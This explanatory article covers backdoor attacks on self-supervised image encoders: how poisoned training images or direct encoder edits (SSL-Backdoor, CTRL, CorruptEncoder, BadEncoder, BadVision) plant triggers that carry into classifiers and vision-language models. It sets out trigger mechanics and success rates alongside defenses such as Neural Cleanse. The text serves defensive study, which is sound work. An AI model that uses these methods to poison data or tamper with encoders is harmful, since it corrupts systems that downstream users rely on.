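# Detecting and removing backdoors in self-supervised image encoders

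## Self-supervised image encoders and what counts as a backdoor in one

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so one encoder can serve many purposes. For example, a traffic authority and an online shop can each add their own small classifier to the same encoder. Self-supervised pretraining produces such encoders from unlabeled images. It takes a lot of computing, so ordinary users tend to download an encoder published by a third party, as Feng, Tao and colleagues note in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023).

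A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in an encoder. The encoder works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small colored square in one corner, it outputs an embedding typical of a different class chosen by the attacker. Classifiers built on the encoder are then prone to predicting that class. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) and *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) described attacks of this kind within months of each other.

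### Training without labels

When there are no labels, the training signal has to come from the images themselves. The usual method trains the network to match altered pictures that came from the same original. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, the easiest version to follow. The training program alters each photograph twice at random, cropping and resizing a region, distorting the colors and blurring the result. The encoder turns each altered copy, or "view", into an embedding *h*, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*. Training adjusts both networks so that the *z* vectors of two views of the same photograph are similar to each other and different from those of other photographs.

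Agreement here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have similarity 24/25, or 0.96.

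Each training step uses a batch of *N* photographs and so 2*N* views. For a view *i* and its partner *j*, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\;k\neq i}^{2N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projected vectors of the two partners, and log is the natural logarithm. The index *k* runs over every view in the batch except *i*, so the denominator includes the partner and the 2(*N* − 1) views of other photographs, which serve as negatives. The temperature τ is positive, and a smaller τ makes a given difference in similarity count more. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, and the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The full loss averages this per-pair loss over all pairs, in both orders.

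Suppose a batch holds two photographs, a dog and a ship, and τ is 0.5. One view of the dog has similarity 0.9 with its partner and similarities 0.1 and −0.2 with the two views of the ship. Dividing by τ and taking exponentials gives 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The fraction is 6.05/7.94 = 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. If the partner's similarity were only 0.1, the fraction would be 0.39 and the loss 0.94. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which pulls the two views of the dog together and pushes the views of the ship away from them. Real batches are far larger. Chen and colleagues had 16,382 negatives for each pair in a batch of 8,192 photographs. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

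This loss does not use object labels such as "dog" or "ship". An encoder can lower it by using any feature that two views of a photograph share and other photographs lack, even if that feature has little to do with the object in the picture. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to have similar colors, and that color histograms alone were enough to tell images apart. They suspected that networks would exploit this shortcut and concluded that cropping has to be combined with color distortion.

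Two other methods recur in the research on backdoors. MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*) keeps a contrastive loss but takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from earlier batches, so the number of negatives doesn't depend on the batch size. A second encoder fills the queue, and its weights are a slow moving average of the main encoder's, which keeps old and new entries comparable. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) uses no negatives. An "online" network takes one view of an image and learns to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for the other view. This training could collapse, because a network that gave every image the same vector would predict perfectly but be useless. Grill and colleagues did not observe collapse, and they hypothesize that an extra prediction layer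 on the online side, together with the slow copy, prevents it.

### Linear probes and clusters

The standard way to judge an encoder is a linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder's weights, passes labeled images through it and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. For each class, the classifier takes the dot product of the embedding with a learned weight vector and adds a learned constant, then it picks the class with the highest total. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects how well the encoder has already separated the classes. SimCLR reached 76.5 percent accuracy this way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which matched a standard network trained with labels. The classifier receives only the embedding, so if an encoder gives a ship and a truck the same embedding, no classifier trained on top of it can tell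 them apart.

Clustering, most often with k-means, can group embeddings without labels. The algorithm starts with *K* initial centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the mean of its assigned embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The user must choose *K* in advance, but Zheng, Xue and colleagues note in *SSL-Cleanse* (2023) that the right number for unlabeled data is often unknown even to the encoder's developers. A cluster is also only a proxy for a class. For example, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for ImageNet-100, which contains about 127,000 training images from 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

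### A formal definition

Let *f* be a clean encoder and *f*′ the suspect one. Let *x* be any image, *x* ⊕ *e* the same image with the trigger *e* on it, and *r* a reference image of the target class. In the formulation of Jia and colleagues, a successful backdoor makes three similarities high:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),\,f(x)),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(f'(r),\,f(r))$$

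The first condition hides the backdoor by giving clean images the same embeddings they would have without it. The second creates the backdoor by placing the embeddings of triggered images from every class close to that of the reference image. The third keeps the reference image's own embedding where it was. Otherwise, a classifier might misclassify the reference image, and the triggered images would then be assigned to a class the attacker didn't intend. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version, in which *f*′(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) on clean inputs and the trigger moves an image into the embedding cluster of the target class.

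Feng and colleagues took 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and computed the average cosine similarity among their embeddings. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger to every image raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, it raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99, which means that unrelated images ended up with almost the same embedding.

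An encoder can count as backdoored without that degree of crowding, because the attack works as long as triggered embeddings fall on the target's side of the classifier's boundary. Zheng and colleagues warn that when the attacker only adds altered images to the training data, triggered images of different classes do not consistently get similar embeddings. A detector that looks for a single dense cluster may therefore miss a working backdoor.

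A backdoored encoder can be compared with a clean one vector by vector if the attacker made it by editing a finished encoder. An encoder trained from scratch on poisoned images has no clean original, and a second training run with different random starting weights would arrange its coordinates differently even without an attack. "Close" then has to mean that images that are similar in one encoder are similar in the other, or only that classifiers built on the two are about equally accurate.

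### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Experimenters report clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the downstream classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. The ASR is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the classifier assigns to that class.

The ImageNet-100 validation set has 50 images for each of 100 classes, so 4,950 images remain when the target class is left out. The tester pastes the trigger on all of these and counts the false positives, which are the images that the classifier now puts in the target class. Tejankar and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of the 4,950 images that are false positives.

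Saha and colleagues pasted a 50 × 50 pixel patch on about 650 images of Rottweilers, half of that class, and pretrained encoders on the resulting dataset. The table gives their counts and the ASR calculated from them.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | False positives with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, clean | 49.9% | 25 | 0.5% |
| MoCo v2, backdoored | 49.9% | 458 | 9.3% |
| BYOL, clean | 60.0% | 32 | 0.6% |
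| BYOL, backdoored | 62.5% | 966 | 19.5% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor here, and for BYOL it even rose. The ASR is well below 100 percent, but it is many times the rate the same patch produces on a clean encoder. It also varies widely with the target. In an earlier draft of the paper, Saha and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class and trained the probe on the full labeled set. With MoCo v2, they counted 409 false positives (8 percent) when the target was "ambulance" and 4,024 (81 percent) when it was "laptop". Each target had its own trigger, so the class may not account for all of the gap. A single ASR is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the target, the trigger and the training method.

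Definitions also differ slightly between papers. Jia and colleagues put the trigger on all test images, including those of the target class. On STL-10, which has ten classes, their clean encoder therefore has an "attack success rate" of 10.4 percent, roughly what the target class's own images would contribute. They also use "clean accuracy" only for the clean encoder and "backdoored accuracy" for the backdoored encoder.

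### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Adversarial examples, like backdoors, make a network produce the wrong output for a picture that a person would read correctly. To create one, the attacker works out a small change to the picture's pixels and leaves the trained network unchanged. A backdoor attacker has to interfere with some stage of training, and the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two attacks on that basis.

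Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples in that the attacker has tampered with the model, but reuse doesn't reliably separate the two. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes in its comparison that attackers usually craft an adversarial change for one particular input, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on any. But universal adversarial patches fool an untouched network on most pictures, and *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) treats their effect as the same as that of a pixel-pattern backdoor. Tampering lets the attacker use a smaller pattern, and the same paper describes a backdoor in an ImageNet model whose trigger is a single pixel. A large enough pattern will mislead even a clean encoder, so a defender who finds a misleading pattern has to consider its size before treating it as evidence of a backdoor.

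Backdoors and natural adversarial examples also differ in who can exploit them. Anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, while the backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) require a secret key that only the malicious trainer and chosen associates know. Not all backdoors have this protection. A colored square is a much weaker secret, since anyone who sees or reconstructs it can paste it on a picture. Several defenses try to reconstruct it.

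A backdoor differs from poisoning that only makes a model worse. A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, summarized by the OECD, sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. Poisoned data that lowers accuracy on all images harms availability, and the owner can notice the drop in ordinary testing. A backdoor harms integrity without affecting ordinary test results. One experiment in the draft by Saha and colleagues is a borderline case. They pasted a trigger on about 6,500 training images drawn at random from all classes. Accuracy on triggered images averaged 41.7 percent, against 46.6 percent for a clean encoder, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point. That encoder has a trigger but no target class, so it falls outside the definition above.

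### Two kinds of attacker, three questions for the defender

In data poisoning, the attacker only supplies images. Saha and colleagues imagine someone who posts altered pictures on public websites and waits for a scraper to collect them. This attacker doesn't control training and doesn't need to know anything about the network or its settings. Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 images, about half a percent of the training set.

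In training manipulation, the attacker produces the encoder. Jia and colleagues describe a dishonest provider who pretrains and shares an encoder, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, perhaps on GitHub. Both can choose the loss function and so shape the embeddings of triggered images directly, whereas a data poisoner has to hope that training will link the trigger to the intended embedding. Neither attacker tampers with the downstream classifier or its data.

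What a defender can do depends on what the defender has. Someone about to pretrain an encoder holds the images and can throw some out. Tejankar and colleagues work from this position, without labels, without any trusted clean data and without knowing the trigger or the target. Their question is: *is this training image poisoned?*

Someone who downloads a pretrained encoder has its weights but seldom its pretraining set. Feng and colleagues assume the defender has limited or no access to that set, reasoning that a defender who had all of it could simply train a new encoder. Retraining would remove the backdoor only if the data were clean. Zheng and colleagues allow the defender a small number of unlabeled images, which may come from outside the pretraining set. In this setting, the defender must decide whether the encoder as a whole is backdoored.

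A customer of a cloud service has less still. The customer sends in a picture and gets back a vector. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, take up this black-box position, in which the defender knows neither the training data nor the attack but may consult public models such as DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder. What remains to ask is: *does this input carry a trigger?*

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the attacker edited the encoder after training, a search of its pretraining images can find nothing even though the encoder has a backdoor. Poisoned images also do not always produce a backdoor. In the draft by Saha and colleagues, the same kind of poisoned data led to 2,383 false positives on average with MoCo v2 and to 31 with Jigsaw, an older method that learns by working out the order of shuffled image pieces. Someone who knows that an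 encoder is backdoored still cannot say which future images will carry the trigger.

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the defender is judging. Wrongly discarding a few hundred of 127,000 training images does almost no harm, but wrongly rejecting an encoder wastes an entire pretraining run, and wrongly flagging an input turns away a legitimate user.

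## How a backdoor enters an encoder and reaches downstream tasks

Downstream classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherit the backdoor without any further action by the attacker. What a classifier inherits depends on its task, so attack success rates (ASRs) for different tasks do not always measure the same thing.

### Why matching two views ties a trigger to a class

Suppose some dog images in a pretraining set contain the trigger and no other images do. The training program crops two views from one of these images, and by chance one view contains the trigger and some lawn while the other contains the dog's head. The loss is lower when the two views have similar embeddings, so the training step moves the trigger's embedding toward that of a dog. Saha and colleagues propose this explanation for their attack. After enough of these training steps, the trigger tends to produce a dog-like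 embedding even on a picture of a ship.

The chance that only one of the two views contains the trigger depends on how often a crop keeps it. If each crop contains the trigger with probability *p*, independently of the other crop, this chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.5, that is half of all pairs. For *p* = 0.1, it is 18 percent, and another 81 percent of pairs have no trigger in either view, so the encoder learns nothing about it from them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) tested a patch fixed in the lower right corner of the poisoned images, where crops often miss it. The attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 10.5 percent, about chance level for ten classes. With the patch at random positions, it was 33.2 percent.

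The trigger also has to appear on only one class. When Saha and colleagues poisoned about 1,300 images of a single class, accuracy on triggered test images was 8 points lower than when they spread the trigger over five times as many images from all classes. They think the encoder had no single class to associate with the trigger when it appeared on every class.

If pulling views together causes the backdoor, pretraining methods that don't do this should resist it. Jigsaw and RotNet, an older method that learns by predicting a picture's rotation, both resisted the attack by Saha and colleagues. RotNet gave 49 false positives on average, compared with 2,463 for BYOL. BYOL has no negatives, so the pull between matching views seems to be enough to create the backdoor. However, Jigsaw and RotNet produced much weaker encoders, with clean accuracies of 46 and 48 percent against BYOL's 78 percent,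 and weak encoders may be harder to backdoor in general. Results from Tejankar and colleagues, who tested a poisoned BYOL encoder at several points during training, are consistent with this. With "ambulance" as the target, the encoder gave 68 false positives after 20 passes through the data, when clean accuracy was 27 percent, and 896 after 200 passes, when it was 67 percent.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, ran a more direct test by keeping the pretraining method and poisoned images the same and changing only the random alterations that create the views. With all alterations in place, the ASR was 89.9 percent. Without random cropping, it fell to 2 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 61 to 31 percent. With cropping alone, clean accuracy was 45 percent and the ASR was still 69.3 percent. A weaker encoder alone therefore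 doesn't explain the collapse in ASR, at least for this attack.

Cropping can't be the whole explanation, though, because some triggers cover the entire picture and so appear in both views. Li and colleagues explain this case by treating the embedding of a triggered image as a mixture:

$$f(x\oplus e)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,f(e)$$

Here *x* is a clean image of the target class, *e* is the trigger and α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the result. The formula is only approximately true of real encoders. Let $x^+$ and $e^+$ be the image and the trigger as they appear in the second view. The dot product of the two views' embeddings is then

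$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(e)^\top f(e^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(e^+)+f(e)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the two views of the dog match, and the second does the same for the trigger. The third grows when the dog and the trigger have similar embeddings, so training that raises the total also moves the trigger's embedding toward the dog's. Li and colleagues call this effect entanglement. The third term's weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9, so the effect is weak when the trigger has very little influence or overwhelms the rest of the image.

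The attack must also work on images from other classes. For a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class, Li and colleagues prove that the expected similarity is at least

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.40 at α = 0.5, reaches about 0.55 near α = 0.78 and drops below zero at α = 0.95. The proof relies on idealized assumptions about how an encoder spreads out its embeddings, and a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls.

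They put the trigger on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all classes and found each one's 100 nearest neighbors among altered copies of clean images. As they made the trigger stronger, the share of neighbors from the target class rose from 0 to 100 percent, then gradually fell back to 0. The ASR followed a similar curve with some delay. In a classifier trained with labels, the ASR instead rose to about 100 percent and stayed there, because that training ties the trigger directly to a label and doesn't depend on the embeddings mixing.

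### Three poisoning attacks

Saha and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor attack puts a visible colored patch on images of the target class. Its attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the encoder. Tejankar and colleagues repeated the attack with ten target-trigger pairs, poisoning 0.5 percent of ImageNet-100. With the small ResNet-18 network, the average ASR was 14.2 percent for MoCo v2 and 42.0 percent for BYOL. With a larger vision transformer, it was 34.5 percent for MoCo v3. Doubling the number of poisoned images raised the MoCo v3 average to 51.2 percent.

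Papers that propose newer attacks tend to describe SSL-Backdoor as weak. Zhang and colleagues say its ASR is below 10 percent, although their results include 14.3 percent on one downstream task and 18.3 percent for one target class. They used MoCo v2, the method for which Tejankar and colleagues found the lowest ASR. Removing SSL-Backdoor from a MoCo v2 encoder is therefore an easier test of a defense than removing it from a BYOL encoder.

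CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues, replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, so random cropping rarely removes it. The pattern slightly strengthens certain frequencies in the color channels, to which human eyes are not very sensitive. With 1 percent of the pretraining images poisoned, the ASR was 61.9 to 85.3 percent on CIFAR-10, depending on the pretraining method, and 42.3 to 83.9 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, it was only 20.4 to 39.2 percent.

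Li and colleagues also report that, on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 36 to 99 percent when they made the trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images, rather than equally strong. An attacker can therefore hide a faint pattern in the training data and use a stronger one later without affecting clean accuracy. Their results also suggest that CTRL is sensitive to the choice of network, although they describe it as insensitive. The ASR was 85.3 percent with ResNet-18 and 38.3 percent with ShuffleNet-V2, a compact network for mobile devices.

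In SSL-Backdoor, both views of a poisoned image come from the same photograph of the target class, so the encoder can presumably match them by the object alone and has little need for the trigger. CorruptEncoder, by Zhang and colleagues, criticizes this method and instead uses composite pictures that show an object of the target class and the trigger in separate places on an unrelated background. Often one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, and the encoder can then match them only by linking the two. The attacker needs just three pictures of the target class, whereas SSL-Backdoor and CTRL use hundreds.

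Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on encoders pretrained with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes (set A). Each attack added 650 poisoned images, or 0.5 percent of the set. The downstream tasks were the same 100 classes, another 100 ImageNet classes (set B), pet breeds and flower species.

| Downstream task | No attack | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet set A | 0.4% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
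| ImageNet set B | 0.4% | 14.3% | 20.5% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 1.5% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 0% | 1% | 18% | 89% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of a clean encoder's on all four tasks. In each row, the attacker chose a target class from that task in advance and used pictures of that class to make the poisoned images. The table therefore shows how well an attack works on the task it was aimed at, rather than how one backdoored encoder affects four different tasks.

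### Editing the encoder directly

In BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, the attacker takes a finished encoder and trains it further with a loss that rewards the three similarities in the formal definition. The attacker doesn't poison the pretraining set, so there is no poison rate. In the main experiments, Jia and colleagues used 50,000 unlabeled images and a single reference image from the internet.

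A backdoored encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7 percent on STL-10, 98.6 percent on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and 99.1 percent on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). With a clean encoder, the same triggers gave 2.8 percent on GTSRB and 37.5 percent on SVHN. The SVHN baseline is high because the target class, the digit one, is the most common in the dataset. An ASR on unbalanced data therefore needs to be compared with the clean encoder's ASR.

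All three parts of the loss were necessary. When Jia and colleagues left out the part that moves triggered images, the ASR on STL-10 was 9.5 percent. Without the part that holds the reference image in place, it was 59.2 percent. Without the part that protects clean images, clean accuracy fell from 76 to 50 percent and the ASR fell to 9.1 percent, because the downstream classifier no longer classified the reference image correctly.

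The attack also worked on encoders published by large companies. The ASR was at least 98.9 percent on all three tasks with both an ImageNet encoder from Google and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP can also classify pictures without a trained classifier, by comparing an image's embedding with those of captions such as "A photo of a truck". When CLIP was used this way, the ASR was at least 99.8 percent, even though Jia and colleagues did not alter the text encoder.

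### What a downstream classifier inherits

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers. It maps clean trucks near (1, 0) and clean ships near (0, 1), but its backdoor maps triggered images of every class to about (0.95, 0.10). A linear probe trained on clean trucks and ships learns the weights (1, 0) for "truck" and (0, 1) for "ship", with both bias terms zero. A triggered ship then scores 0.95 for "truck" and 0.10 for "ship", so the probe classifies it as a truck, although nobody has tampered with the probe or its training data.

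Suppose another user trains a new probe to tell ships, buses and frogs apart. Buses lie at (0.8, 0.6) and frogs at (−1, 0), and the probe uses these positions as its weight vectors. The triggered ship scores 0.82 for "bus", 0.10 for "ship" and −0.95 for "frog", so the probe answers "bus". This is an error, but not the one the attacker planned. If the task had only ships and frogs, the probe would label the triggered ship correctly by luck, but it would also label every triggered frog "ship".

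In this example the winning class is also the nearest one, because the weight vectors have equal length and point at the classes. In real probes the two can differ, for instance when the learned constants favor common classes.

The general rule doesn't depend on the type of classifier. Let *g* be any downstream classifier and suppose the backdoor works perfectly, so that a triggered image gets exactly the embedding of the reference image *r*. Then

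$$g(f'(x\oplus e))=g(f'(r))$$

If triggered images have the same embedding as *r*, the classifier predicts the same class for them as for *r*. This holds for a linear probe, a deeper network or a comparison with captions, as long as the user keeps the encoder's weights frozen. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder and can weaken the backdoor. In practice, the embeddings of triggered images are only close to that of *r*, so the classifier can predict a different class for some of them when a class boundary runs between their embeddings and that of *r*.

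Every classifier built on a frozen encoder therefore inherits the altered mapping. A classifier makes the error the attacker chose only if its task includes the target class and it assigns the reference image to that class.

Results from Jia and colleagues illustrate the second requirement. In separate attacks targeting the "truck" class of STL-10, three reference pictures of trucks gave ASRs of 99.7, 11.6 and 0.2 percent. The downstream classifiers had misclassified the second and third pictures. The trigger still had a strong effect in the third attack. About a tenth of the test images were real trucks, so an ASR of 0.2 percent means that the trigger caused nearly all of them to be misclassified. The classifier had inherited the mapping but made a different error from the one the attacker wanted. Using all three pictures in one attack brought the ASR back to 99.2 percent.

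### Tasks with and without the target class

There is less evidence on tasks that lack the target class. Feng and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder with an SVHN image of the digit one as the target, then trained classifiers for SVHN, STL-10 and GTSRB. The ASR on SVHN was 100 percent. They left the entries for STL-10 and GTSRB blank, which is reasonable because neither dataset has a class for the digit one. The trigger may still have affected those classifiers, but the experiment was about scanning them for backdoors, so Feng and colleagues didn't report which classes the triggered images were assigned to. Jia and colleagues don't report this either, and give only clean accuracy for tasks the attacker had not targeted.

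To see where such images go, Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder's pretraining data with "truck" as the target and trained a classifier on a dataset without that exact class. The classifier tended to label triggered images "bus", "pickup truck" or "train", much as in the two-dimensional example. In another test, they pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55.7 percent on clean images and 20.5 percent on triggered ones. An attacker who only wants a classifier to fail may therefore not need a matching class.

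Tejankar and colleagues tested an attack that poisons pretraining data to target a particular downstream task. They chose a class from Food101, a dataset with 101 kinds of food, put the trigger on 700 of its images and added these to ImageNet-100. After pretraining an encoder with BYOL, they trained a linear classifier for all 101 foods and put the trigger on the 5,050 validation images. On average over four target classes, the classifier wrongly assigned 3,127 of the 5,000 images from other classes to the target, an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.5 percent. With a clean encoder, it wrongly assigned 28.

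False positives ranged from 2,158 for panna cotta to 4,317 for deviled eggs. On clean images, the backdoored encoder's accuracy was 47.9 percent, slightly above the clean encoder's 47.6 percent. On triggered images, its accuracy was 12.4 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for the clean encoder. The patch therefore lowered accuracy by about eight points by covering part of the picture or distracting the encoder, and the backdoor lowered it by another 27.

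An attacker can thus use a few hundred images to plant a backdoor for a class that ImageNet-100 was not collected to cover. However, the setup favored the attacker in one respect, because the 700 poisoned pictures were the target class's entire training set, and the downstream classifier later learned the class from the same pictures without the trigger. An attacker who posts pictures online would rarely know a future user's training data so well. Zhang and colleagues avoided this overlap by taking CorruptEncoder's three reference images from the downstream test sets.

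Zheng and colleagues report the result that is hardest to interpret. They poisoned the pretraining data of a CIFAR-10 encoder and measured the attack success rate on three downstream tasks before and after applying their defense.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 48.3% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| STL-10 | 77.5% | 36.6% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
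| GTSRB | 72.0% | 38.3% | 71.0% | 1.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figures match those Zheng and colleagues give elsewhere for SSL-Backdoor with BYOL, so this is probably the same encoder. STL-10 shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10, so an ordinary ASR makes sense there. GTSRB contains only traffic signs and shares no class with CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues define the ASR as the share of evaluated images that carry the trigger and are classified as the target class, but they do not say in the main text which traffic sign was the target.

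The ASR on GTSRB must count triggered images assigned to one particular class, or perhaps a few. If it counted every mistake on triggered images, it could hardly fall to 1 percent after the defense, because the classifier still got 29 percent of clean images wrong. Zheng and colleagues may have used the sign that attracted the most triggered images as the target. Or the test program may have compared class numbers, so that a sign with the same number as the CIFAR-10 target counted as a success.

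On either reading, 38 percent of triggered images went to one of the 43 classes, compared with about 2 percent under an even spread. That is good evidence that the GTSRB classifier inherited the altered mapping, but it isn't evidence that an attacker who poisons CIFAR-10 can choose a traffic sign in advance. Someone with access to the finished classifier could still find out which sign the trigger produces and exploit that.

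### Vision-language models

A vision-language model doesn't restrict an attacker to a fixed list of classes, as a classifier does. It passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. Developers often take an existing encoder and keep it frozen while they train the rest of the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) studied two such models: LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA encoder.

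Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, manipulates the encoder's training using only 5,000 images and no knowledge of the language model. It trains the encoder to represent triggered images much like a target picture, a cat lying on a carpet. The trigger is too faint for people to notice. Liu and Zhang had LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 caption 10,000 triggered images from five datasets, and counted the attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target picture. It succeeded in 100 percent of cases with LLaVA and 98 to 99 percent with MiniGPT-4. In a separate test on 2,000 images, LLaVA never gave the false caption for an image without the trigger.

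Liu and Zhang also optimized a pattern of the same strength against the unmodified encoders to test whether it could mislead the models without a backdoor. It succeeded in 10 to 53 percent of cases with LLaVA and in at most 3 percent with MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect came from the change to the encoder.

A backdoor made for classifiers does not always work on vision-language models. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to attack these models, its success rate was 99 to 100 percent with MiniGPT-4 but no more than 4 percent with LLaVA, whose answers to clean images also got much worse. Language models receive a far more detailed encoder output than the short vector a classifier uses, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers, and the attacker has to control all of it. Liu and Zhang suspect that LLaVA's CLIP encoder, which is smaller than MiniGPT-4's EVA encoder, could not learn the backdoor and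 keep working normally.

BadVision also harms tasks other than captioning. Across eight tests of image understanding, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6 percent in LLaVA, while results on clean images dropped by only 1.4 points. In two of the tests, LLaVA answered questions about pictures and still got nearly 35 percent right with the trigger present. Over a third of those questions had only two possible answers, and LLaVA got 54 percent of these right, which is close to guessing. It got 14.7 percent of the open-ended questions right.

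Liu and Zhang then moved the backdoored encoder from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version. The attack again succeeded on every triggered image, without further backdoor training.

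## Why defenses built for labeled classifiers miss encoder backdoors

When the first attacks on self-supervised encoders appeared in 2021, researchers already had several ways to find backdoors in ordinary classifiers. Tests on encoders have repeatedly used Neural Cleanse, ABS and activation clustering. All three depend on class labels, which an encoder doesn't have. A defender can train a downstream classifier, which does have labels, and scan that instead, but the scans often still miss the backdoor.

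### Neural Cleanse

A classifier normally mistakes a ship for a truck only after large changes to the picture. If it has a backdoor that targets "truck", a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on pictures of every other class. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign almost any picture to that label, then checks whether one label's pattern is much smaller than the others.

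A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping it on a picture *x* gives

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

For each label *y*, the program adjusts *m* and Δ to minimize

$$\ell(y,F(x'))+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here *F* is the whole classifier and ℓ is its classification loss, which is low when *F* assigns *x*′ to *y*. The last term sums the mask's values to measure the trigger's size. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favors small triggers, and the program adjusts it so that the trigger still makes *F* assign more than 99 percent of the clean pictures to *y*.

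The search yields one trigger size *s* per label. The program then computes an anomaly index for each:

$$\frac{|s-\mathrm{median}|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A label is suspect if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

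Suppose five labels have trigger sizes of 100, 95, 105, 98 and 20. The median is 98, the distances from it are 2, 3, 7, 0 and 78, and the MAD is 3, so the denominator is 4.45. The trigger of size 20 scores 78/4.45, or about 17.5, while the trigger of size 105 scores about 1.6, under the threshold. With so few labels, the index can also raise false alarms. If the last size were 88 instead of 20, the median and MAD would stay the same, and 88 would be flagged with a score of 2.2 although it is close to the other sizes.

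All six backdoored classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, while the clean versions scored below 2. The traffic-sign classifier had a 16-pixel trigger, and Neural Cleanse recovered one of size 14.7 in the same place. Larger triggers are harder to find. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught every trigger covering up to 4 percent of the picture, 40 percent of those covering 6 percent, and none of the larger ones.

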